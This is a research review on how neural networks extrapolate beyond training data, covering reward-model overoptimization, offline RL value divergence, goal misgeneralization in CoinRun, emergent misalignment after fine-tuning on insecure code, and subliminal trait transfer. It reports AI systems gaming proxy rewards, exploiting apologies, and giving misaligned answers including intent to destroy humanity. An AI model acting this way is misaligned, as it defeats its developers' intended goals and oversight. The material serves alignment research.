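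Transformers can also succeed where methods that use a fixed measure of similarity fail. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained a small transformer with layer normalization on rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. Under Rule 150, one of the rules it studied, a cell's next value is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours (1 if an odd number of the three are 1). The training loss left out some patterns. Methods that interpolate between the raw inputs, or between the transformer's initial encodings of them, got 0% of the held-out patterns right. A simple classifier could read the correct answers from the transformer's later activations in 94% to 100% of cases.

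The kernel models of Lippl and Stachenfeld cannot compute XOR for unseen pairs, so this is a clear case of a network that learns features going beyond the theory of fixed features. But the training data may have helped. In some versions of the training, the transformer predicted four time steps in a row. A wrong value for a held-out pattern at one step could then cause an error at a later, visible position, so the data contained indirect evidence about the missing cases.

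## How do learned reward and value functions extrapolate?

When a network's output is used as a reward, another system searches for the inputs with the highest output. If the network overestimates the reward somewhere outside its training data, the search tends to end up there. By contrast, when a network predicts something like a person's age, a bad prediction on an unfamiliar input matters only if such an input happens to come up.

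### The maximum at the edge

Suppose the true reward is −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3, and a network is trained on it only at x = 0, 1 and 2, where it equals −9, −4 and −1. By Hanin's theorem, the smallest-weight network that fits these points continues the line through the last two, 3x − 7. It predicts a reward of 2 at x = 3 and 23 at x = 10, where the true rewards are 0 and −49.

This function keeps rising, so an optimizer that can choose any x from 0 up to some limit B always chooses B, where the true reward is −(B − 3)². Raising B increases the true reward until B = 3. At B = 4 the true reward is no higher than that of the best training example, and beyond that it is lower. The function's error averages about 20 between x = 0 and x = 10, but if B = 10, the optimizer chooses x = 10, where the error is 72, the largest in the range.

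An example from beyond the peak would help, but more examples between 0 and 2 would not, because the true reward is still rising at 2. If the optimizer tries x = 10 and the network then also trains on the reward there, −49, the new minimum-norm fit decreases beyond x = 2 and has its maximum between 1.82 and 2.

With several inputs, the optimizer needs only one direction in which the output rises. Wherever a ReLU network is linear and not constant, its output rises in half of all directions.

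Layer normalization bounds the output. The last column of the table uses the earlier examples' small normalized network with biases, in the kernel regime.

| x | True reward | Smallest weights | Layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −0.10 |
| 10 | −49 | 23 | 1.06 |
| 100 | −9,409 | 293 | 1.43 |

The normalized network's prediction tends to 1.47, so the network no longer predicts enormous rewards. But the prediction still increases up to x = 10, so the optimizer still chooses that point and gets a reward of −49.

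The ceiling does help if there is also a penalty for large x. Suppose the penalty is 1 per unit of x. The minimum-norm fit rises by 3 per unit, so the optimizer still goes to the edge. The normalized network's slope drops below 1 at about x = 2.3, so the optimizer stops there, close to the best choice of 2.5.

### Value functions trained on recorded data

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Many methods learn a value function Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with each later reward discounted by a factor γ per step. Q-learning trains Q(s, a) towards the target

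r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received and s′ is the next state. The maximum covers every available action a′, including actions that never occur in the data. In offline RL, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot try those actions. If the network overestimates one of them, the error enters the training target and spreads to the recorded actions.

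Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. Their term covers missing data, poor estimates of what follows an action, and a training loss that gives too little weight to situations that arise under the new policy. Only missing data involves predictions outside the training support.

They trained agents on three kinds of recorded data from a simulated one-legged robot:

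- a million steps from an agent that added a lot of random noise to its actions
- the experience of another agent that was learning at the same time
- a million steps from an expert.

In all three cases the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. When the two agents learned at the same time, they used the same algorithm and the same data, but the offline agent did worse in every trial. The offline agent trained on expert data soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates rapidly diverged.

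Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors overrated actions, even if the estimates for unfamiliar actions are right on average. For example, if ten actions have the same true value and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 too high. An agent that can act would try the overrated action and learn its real value, but an offline agent learns only from data already collected. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore restrict the offline agent to actions like those in the data. They prove that in problems with finitely many states and no randomness, this restriction lets Q-learning match or beat the policy that collected the data.

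### Why the estimates run away

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, use the neural tangent kernel K to explain how Q-value estimates can grow without limit. Let x be a recorded state and action, and let x* be the next state with the action that currently has the highest value there. If Q(x) is below its target, a training step raises Q(x) in proportion to K(x, x). The same step raises Q(x*) in proportion to K(x*, x), so the target rises in proportion to γK(x*, x), where γ is the discount factor. If γK(x*, x) is larger than K(x, x), the target rises faster than Q(x), and the gap grows at every step.

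Take x = 1, x* = 2 and γ = 0.99. In the small network with biases, K(x, x) is 2 and γK(x*, x) is 2.82, so the estimate diverges. With layer normalization, these values are 1 and 0.89, and the estimate converges.

For a whole dataset, the condition involves the matrix

A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X),

where X lists the recorded inputs, X* lists the corresponding next inputs, and G contains the kernel values between them. Yue and colleagues prove that the errors diverge exactly when A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. The theorem assumes that the chosen actions, and the kernel apart from its overall size, settle down during training. They observed both in their experiments but do not know why it happens.

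The theory predicts that, for two-layer networks trained by plain gradient descent, the reciprocal of the error falls linearly and reaches zero after a finite number of steps. In one run, a line fitted to steps 450 to 500 predicted a breakdown at step 605, and the network's values became undefined at that step.

When value estimates diverged, the chosen actions moved to the border of the permitted set. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the linear growth of ReLU networks far from the origin. The linear extrapolation theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it describes the limit of large distances and the permitted actions are bounded. But the optimizer still chooses an action on the border whenever the network's output rises all the way there, as in the example with one input.

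### Layer normalization as a remedy

Yue and colleagues added layer normalization to the value networks of existing offline methods. On six tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze, one method's average score over the last ten training checkpoints rose from 29.6 to 80.8. The average score at each run's best checkpoint rose only from 75.4 to 87.4, so much of the improvement came from preventing scores from collapsing late in training.

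They also kept only 1% of the recorded transitions for nine movement tasks. Layer normalization then raised the total scores of two methods, CQL from 50 to 300 and TD3+BC from 70 to 228. It made little difference with the full data. Weight decay and dropout, two other common ways of restraining a network, did not stop the divergence.

Layer normalization doesn't guarantee convergence, though. Suppose two recorded transitions start at x = −1 and x = 1 and both lead to x = 0, with γ = 0.99. In the small normalized network, K(x, x) is 1, the kernel between −1 and 1 is 0.159, and the kernel between 0 and either of them is 0.643. If both estimates have the same error, it grows at a rate proportional to

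2 × 0.99 × 0.643 − 1 − 0.159 = 0.11.

This is positive, so the estimates diverge. Without normalization the corresponding number is −0.52, and they converge. The divergence here comes from an input between the recorded ones, not one far away from them.

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn from equal parts recorded data and new experience. The method relies on layer normalization to bound a finite network's output, though the bound depends on the weights, which can grow during training.

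Layer normalization made a large difference in practice when recorded data were scarce. Ball and colleagues tested the method on tasks that included spinning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball with a simulated hand. With only 22 human demonstrations, it outperformed earlier methods, but without layer normalization it made no progress on any task. These agents could also try actions and correct their estimates, so the result is weaker evidence about purely offline learning.

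*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) sets a stricter requirement. Beyond the convex hull of the recorded actions, value estimates should level off or fall, and stay below the highest value inside the hull. The normalized network in the reward example fails this test because it rises from −1 at the last example towards 1.47. The method therefore adds a penalty on infeasible actions. When the best action lies outside the data, a requirement like this can keep the optimizer from reaching it. In the example, the optimizer would stay at x = 2 and miss the peak at x = 3.

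### Reward models trained on human preferences

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Responses can't grow without limit along a ray, but the language model can still produce ones unlike any that people have judged.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this optimization continues. Because human judgements are expensive, a large reward model played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller proxy models learned from 90,000 of them. The researchers then optimized against the proxy, either by RL or by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the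 square root of the KL divergence, which quantifies how much the distribution of responses has changed. The true reward, relative to its starting level, followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β·log d) for RL.

α and β are fitted constants. Under the best-of-n formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more data gave higher true rewards.

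The example with one input follows the same formula. Measured from x = 0, the optimizer's true reward at the limit B is B(6 − B), while the predicted reward keeps rising. The example matches the formula only because its true reward is quadratic, so it doesn't explain why the formula fits language models.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar pattern when the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions outside the training distribution, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising, reaching 72%.

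### Evidence that extrapolation is the cause

Gao and colleagues expect the decline to come mainly from responses outside the proxy's training distribution, but they did not test this. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. They trained a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the reward model's training data, and called a response unsupported if it contained a token to which this model gave zero probability. The proxy agreed with the true reward model on 75.91% of comparisons for supported responses and 58.10% for unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew during RL.

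The method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens, which prevents the policy from using them. But the proxy was also wrong on about a quarter of the supported comparisons, and a policy can exploit those errors too.

Researchers can also search for a reward model's errors deliberately. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to look for poor, unfamiliar responses that a reward model scores highly. The policy found such responses even for Nemotron 340B, a very large reward model. Adding these responses to the training data made reward models more robust.

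A reward model trained on few failures can score a robot's mistakes as progress. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, describes a robot that spills nuts outside a plate while two reward models keep raising their scores. It argues that such models need explicit examples of bad behaviour, much as the reward example needed a point beyond the peak.

How a reward model generalizes also depends on how it computes the reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of computing a reward from the same language model. One adds a linear layer on top of the model's internal representation. The other uses the reward that the language model already defines implicitly, without changing its architecture. The implicit version often generalized worse than the linear-layer version when the wording of responses changed,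 even with the same training data and loss.

### Noise and limited data

Noise in a proxy can also make high-scoring responses look better than they are. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting a response whose proxy score is 4 above average then raises the expected true reward by only 2. Gao and colleagues prove that with noise of this kind, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true reward, so such noise can't explain the decline in true reward.

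Uneven noise can make the expected true reward fall as the proxy score rises. Suppose true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy score adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 for most responses but 10 for one in a thousand. A proxy score of 3 then implies an expected true reward of about 2.9, while a score of 6 implies only 0.06, because almost all scores that high come from the noisy responses. If the noisy responses are the unfamiliar ones, the effects of noise and extrapolation are hard to separate.

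Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain without any extrapolation. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and the training data are M comparisons between pairs. A response that appears in no comparison looks exactly like an average one. However a policy uses the data, its expected gain is at most

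σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is here the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1 and K is large, 500 times as much data raises this limit by a factor of only about 1.4.

They tested the formula on proxy models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an R² of 0.992, and a fit to log M itself was almost as good, at 0.990. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies.

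The bound explains why gains level off but not why they fall. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, if the proxy score of each response equals its average true reward given the data, the policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward. Optimizing the proxy then never lowers expected true reward. Expected true reward can fall only if the proxy differs from this average, for example by scoring unfamiliar responses highly without evidence.

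### When the reward itself is wrong

Misspecification is a different problem from poor extrapolation, because a misspecified reward function is wrong even where the network has learned it perfectly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a reward that measured surface features of answers and did not penalize abstaining. The paper proves that the best policy under such a reward is to remain non-committal, and the trained model did so. Its answers became longer, with more citations and jargon. Better extrapolation would not have helped, since the policy had optimized the reward as written.

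Some cases are harder to classify. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses with apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. If good responses in the training data often contained apologies, the reward model may have been accurate on those data and failed only when the policy apologized everywhere, which would be extrapolation. If the annotators simply liked apologies, the error was in the labels.

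New labels can help tell these causes apart. Labeling the responses that the optimized policy now produces would correct an extrapolation error, and labeling the same responses repeatedly would reduce noise. If people prefer responses that only look good, more of their labels will repeat the mistake. Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the reward model k times during RL, with fresh data each time, would add β·d·log k to the final true reward, though they did not test this. Their experiments could not detect mistakes in people's preferences, because the model that supplied the labels also defined the true reward.

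## How have learned goals carried over to situations outside training?

An agent trained on a correct reward function can still pursue the wrong goal after training. Aiming for any of several goals may earn the reward equally well in the situations that come up during training, so the agent could learn any of them. We can tell which one it learned only in situations where those goals call for different behaviour.

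### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations with deep networks of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable outside training but appears to optimize a different reward. One demonstration used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

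Counting how often an agent gets the coin understates the failure, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

Moving the coin puts the agent outside its training support by combining familiar features in a new way, like the camel in the meadow. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every training level, so the training data don't distinguish between the two goals, just as they didn't distinguish between the three rules that fit the same labels.

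More varied training helps agents pursue the intended goal in new situations. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. But this puts the test levels within the training support, so the improvement is not extrapolation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a stricter test, in which an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level then coped with coins anywhere. In a maze game about a mouse looking for cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to considerably enlarge the corner region where the cheese appeared in training before the agent stopped relying on location.

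It is less clear that the CoinRun agent has a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained it with an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of each state. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic had learned something like "be at the wall", neither of which is the goal of getting the coin.

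They also propose a formal test. A policy counts as goal-directed if its behaviour is more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of plain policies, which they call devices. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and they did not apply it to CoinRun. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits a wrong goal well, but it also fits the rule "go right and jump over whatever is in the way".

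### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a similar surprise in language models, called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no comment pointing out the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code. Some answers were misogynistic, and others expressed an intent to destroy humanity.

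Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, repeated the procedure on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They asked the model eight open-ended questions many times each and used another language model to judge the answers. Of the coherent answers, 6.6% were misaligned, compared with the 4.7% Betley and colleagues had reported for the same model.

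The effect depends on the fine-tuning method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, whose width is the rank. When the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B was fine-tuned on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. In a separate comparison of ranks, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice led to misaligned answers about 22% of the time, compared with 1% for good advice.

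Drake and Eberstadt trace the misaligned answers partly to one direction in the model's activations, the average difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference. They interpret low-rank training on insecure code as a shortcut in which the model has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill separately, so it amplifies a "persona" it already had. But the directions they found for four kinds of harmful data overlapped only weakly, with similarities between 0.03 and 0.27, where 1 means identical. This is evidence against one shared goal behind all the cases.

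Harmful content may not be the only cause of broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a public forum. Even the most upvoted answers led to some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones led to more.

The test questions lie outside the fine-tuning data, but everyday questions were surely common in the model's earlier training, so the test goes beyond only the latest training stage. The experiments measure the model's replies to single questions. They show a broad change in behaviour, with an internal cause that researchers can partly remove, but they don't test whether the model would work towards a harmful outcome over several steps or find a way around an obstacle.

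### The broad solution and the narrow one

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why it learns a more general solution instead. To get the narrow solution, they added a KL divergence penalty that discourages the model from changing its answers on other topics. They then compared the two solutions by training loss, weight norm and stability. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general solution was much easier to reach, judged by efficiency and stability. Drake and Eberstadt say it had the lower loss.

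The weight norm matters here because of the preference for small weights discussed earlier. Suppose a general and a narrow change to a model's weights fit the fine-tuning data equally well, but the general change has length 1 and the narrow one has length 1.5. A penalty on the squared length is then 2.25 times as large for the narrow change. Even without a penalty, gradient descent in the kernel regime ends at the exact fit closest to the starting weights. Both cases depend on the norm of the change, whereas the minimum-norm theorems are about the norm of all the weights.

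The comparison is consistent with such a preference, but it can't show that the norm determines the outcome. If the general solution also has a lower loss, training would favour it even if the norm had no effect.

Drake and Eberstadt tested the norm more directly by fine-tuning all the model's weights θ on insecure code, with a penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² on their distance from their starting values θ₀.

| Penalty factor λ | Misaligned answers |
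|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% |

Strengthening the penalty hardly changed the rate of broad misalignment, though it should have raised the rate if the broad solution were simply the nearest one. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the size of the update doesn't explain why full fine-tuning avoids broad misalignment here. But the penalty also reduced the share of insecure code the model wrote from 9.9% to 0%. At the strongest setting, the model had barely learned the task, so the experiment doesn't compare two solutions that fit the data equally well. It also used only this dataset, with a single training run per setting.

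Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using LoRA, and varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a run that was less misaligned on other questions without a higher training loss. The differences they found shrank towards zero as they tested on more questions. Ordinary training therefore doesn't seem to reach the narrow solution by chance, which agrees with Soligo and colleagues, who needed an extra penalty to reach it.

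### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

In the cases so far, the training data contained the behaviour that spread, but Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it. They also proved a theorem about why this happens.

Let a teacher and a student start from the same weights θ₀, and let the teacher's training change its weights by a small amount Δ. Write J(x) for the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs at input x with respect to the weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs at x now differ from the student's by J(x)Δ. The student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference. This changes its weights by

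δ = η·J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ.

The component of this step along the teacher's change has the sign of

δ·Δ = η·‖J(x)Δ‖²,

which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever x is. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the theorem in essentially this form.

If the teacher's change Δ was one small gradient step on a loss L, then Δ = −ε∇L(θ₀), and the student's step changes L by −(η/ε)·‖J(x)Δ‖². The student therefore improves on the teacher's task even if x is unrelated to that task.

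The neural tangent kernel K gives another way to see this. Suppose the network has one output and the teacher trained on a single example x_T, which changed its output at any x by c·K(x, x_T) for some number c. When the student imitates the teacher at x, its own output at x_T changes by

η·c·K(x, x_T)².

Because the kernel value is squared, the student's output moves in the same direction as the teacher's did, unless the kernel value is 0, in which case the student's output does not change. In the small network without biases, for example, a student that imitates only at x = −3 learns nothing from a teacher trained at x = 1. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding matrix formula for networks with several outputs.

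The theorem allows a student to become less like its teacher on some inputs. Take a model with two weights and output θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and a teacher whose training on the input (2, 1) changed its weights by (0.2, 0.1). A student with the same original weights is trained to imitate the teacher at (1, 0). Its output there starts 0.2 below the teacher's, so a training step with learning rate η changes its weights by (0.2η, 0). At (2, 1), the teacher's output rose by 0.5 and the student's by 0.4η. But at (1, −3), the teacher's output fell by 0.1, while the student's rose by 0.2η.

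The result holds only under strict conditions. The teacher and student must share starting weights, because otherwise the gap between their outputs also includes the difference between two unrelated starting functions, and the derivatives no longer match. The teacher's and student's steps must both be small, and the student's must be plain gradient descent. The teacher's step must also change the outputs that the student imitates, because otherwise J(x)Δ is zero.

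### Imitation over many steps

Real training takes many steps, and the theorem covers only the first. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens in later steps, using an experiment from Cloud and colleagues. The teacher and student are small networks with one output for each of the ten handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the first ten outputs. The student, which starts from the same initial weights as the teacher, learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

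Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The imitation step also pointed toward better digit classification in 78% of steps, but the mean cosine between the imitation and classification gradients was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the shared component wherever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. They left negative components in place, so the intervention also pushed slightly against learning digits, but the large drop still suggests that the tiny alignment caused the effect.

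Zhang and Chen found that the student does worse when the teacher has moved too far from the shared start, as expected from a first-order argument. They also trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in clothing pictures, while the student imitated only its outputs for handwritten digits. A small convolutional network passed on almost none of the confusion, while a narrow fully connected one passed on about 41%, and wider ones less. Shared starting weights are therefore not enough to pass on a teacher's change if the outputs the student sees contain little trace of it.

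In the noise experiment, the student was tested on inputs that were hardly outside the support of its training data. The noise pixels cover the same range as the digit pixels, so every digit picture is a possible, though very improbable, noise image. Training left the digit outputs open, because the student never saw a target for them. The experiment shows that a skill transferred, but it gives no evidence about goals.

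### Numbers and favourite animals

In Cloud and colleagues' main experiment with language models, the researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, and have it write sequences of numbers. They filter out anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student also tends to name owls as its favourite animal.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this setup, because an instruction changes the teacher's input but not its weights, which remain the same as the student's. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that connects this setup to the theorem. The instruction acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and fine-tuning on the numbers makes the student add a similar vector. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed over half of the acquired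 preference. In their tests, vectors from one model mostly helped predict only that model's own outputs, which may be why the trait transfers poorly between different models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes a related reason, that the student can acquire the same bias from the numbers only if it shares the structures that turned the teacher's bias into those numbers.

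Two findings fit the theorem badly. Blank and colleagues found that the trait transferred with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, the method the theorem assumes. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappears with full fine-tuning and is strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. The theorem guarantees only that the first step doesn't go in the wrong direction, and such a step can be too small to notice.

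Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depends on the prompt. They fine-tuned a Qwen model, with its standard system prompt in place, on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. At the best rank, the fine-tuned model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the same system prompt, 19.9% with one that called the model ChatGPT, and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. The questions about animals lie outside the number data, so the student carries something over to a new kind of input. But it carries over a tendency to name an animal in a particular context, and the experiments don't show it acting on that preference.

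## Do the theorems apply to learned goals when a situation changes in meaning?

The experiments on learned goals and the theorems on extrapolation both concern what networks do beyond their training data, so it is tempting to use the theorems to predict the goals. The forum post *alignment as function fitting* makes a general case for doing so. It starts from linear regression and concludes that problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, often come down to extrapolating outside the training data. Spelled out, the inference has three premises and a conclusion:

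1. A learned goal is a function that the network computes, or depends on one.
2. Outside the training data, that function takes the default shape that the theorems describe.
3. A situation that has changed in meaning is outside the training data in the theorems' sense.
4. So the theorems give the default shape of learned goals in such situations.

The theorems' three premises come closest to being true for a reward model that receives numerically extreme inputs. All three are doubtful for the CoinRun agent, which merely encountered a coin in an unusual place.

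### Is a goal a function that the network computes?

Everything a network does depends on the functions it computes, but the theorems describe the values of its outputs, while a goal concerns what those outputs bring about. Suppose a heating controller computes the score 20 − T from the temperature T, heats when the score is positive and cools when it is negative. If a network learned this score from temperatures between 10 and 30 degrees and extends it in a straight line, it still heats at −50 degrees. It also heats there if the score levels off, because only the sign matters. If an electrician then swaps the heating and cooling wires, the network still computes the same score from the same readings, but it drives the temperature away from 20.

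People also disagree about whether goals are separate things inside a network. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay that disputes a common argument for expecting AI systems to deceive their developers, contrasts goal realism with goal reductionism. Goal realism holds that goals explain behaviour, as if a system had a slot for its goal and separate machinery for achieving whatever is in the slot. Goal reductionism, which the essay defends, holds that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns in behaviour. On this view, the network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not find a goal that summarises them. The essay argues that training is unlikely to produce a separate slot, because a network that could pursue whatever goal was in the slot would have to maintain abilities that are useless for its current task. If that is right,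 there may be no single goal function whose shape we could look up.

One of the essay's examples suggests that extrapolation could matter anyway. In an imagined hospital, a language model proposes N plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The essay predicts that with a very large N, the chosen plan would exploit the classifier, for example by having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. This is again the problem of the reward maximum at the edge, and it arises whether or not anyone calls the classifier's score a goal. The outcome depends on the language model as well as the shape of the score, because the classifier scores only the plans that the language model proposes.

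A policy can also behave as if it had a value function that nobody built into it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then put them in mazes with two objects. For each agent, they gave every object a score, so that the difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent picks one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent picked more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training didn't require this consistency, because the training mazes contained only one object. But Brown and Young fitted the scores to the agents' choices, and the network may not compute them at any layer, so a theorem about what the network computes doesn't automatically apply to them.

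### Which default?

Most of the theorems describe networks that start from random weights. Fine-tuning a language model starts from pretrained weights, which changes what "default" means. In the kernel regime, for example, the model keeps its pretrained output at any input whose kernel value with every fine-tuning example is 0. The theorems don't derive that output, which depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

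The kernel's eigenfunctions, a list of functions ordered by how quickly training learns them, offer another way to describe a network's preferences. Quintin Pope considered using them for alignment in a roundup of papers on the LessWrong forum. He points out that a freshly initialized network's eigenfunctions are easy to order by frequency, meaning how fast each one varies, but much harder to order by how far learning each one would incline the network towards liking geese. He calls this translation into behaviour the real bottleneck. He is most hopeful about the kernels of pretrained language models, because training has probably reshaped them to make meaningful behaviours easier to learn, but he had found no paper that tried to estimate them.

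Lin (2025) made some progress on small networks in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, which computed the kernels of two trained toy networks, one of which had learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The kernels' leading eigenfunctions matched the features the networks were known to use. This method finds features after training, but predicting a goal requires knowing which features will form. Göring, London and colleagues argue in *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* that existing theories of feature learning mainly measure how strongly features change during training, not how good the resulting features are.

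### Near in pixels, different in meaning

Suppose a game frame has 64 × 64 pixels and a coin covers 16 of them. Moving the coin changes at most 32 of the 4,096 pixels, or less than 1%. Recolouring the background changes thousands, though it should make no difference to what the agent does. Small changes to text can also matter a lot. Replacing "test folder" with "live database" in an instruction to delete files changes only two words. Theorems about inputs whose distance from the origin tends to infinity have little bearing on such cases.

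Sometimes an ordinary input changes in meaning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. One day the station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on. The system has received that reading many times before, but the reading no longer carries any information about the wind.

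A change in meaning can be defined without measuring distance from the training data. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a game level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for a proxy goal, such as going to the corner, falls more than C short of the best achievable true reward there. Suppose a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of later levels are distinguishing, pursuing the proxy loses no true reward on the other levels, and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. If training may return any policy within ε of the best average reward, and α is at most ε, then it may return one that pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than βC on average later. For example, with α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the proxy policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.45 afterwards.

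This theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model the inductive bias that would make it likely. They also prove that training on whichever levels expose the agent's largest losses prevents misgeneralization. This remedy works by bringing the new situations into training, so it requires access to the distinguishing levels and a correct reward in them. *CoinRun* reports that an agent generalized correctly under a milder version, in which it kept learning on levels with moved coins but received no reward information there.

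Broad pretraining makes the boundary of the training data harder to locate. If almost any sentence could appear somewhere in a language model's pretraining text, then almost no prompt is outside the training support, and theorems about inputs outside the support rarely apply. The fine-tuning examples may still cover very little. A model could have been trained on thousands of stories about blackmail without ever being rewarded or punished for blackmailing someone. Anyone using these theorems to infer a model's goals would have to specify which stage of training counts and how rare a situation must be to count as new.

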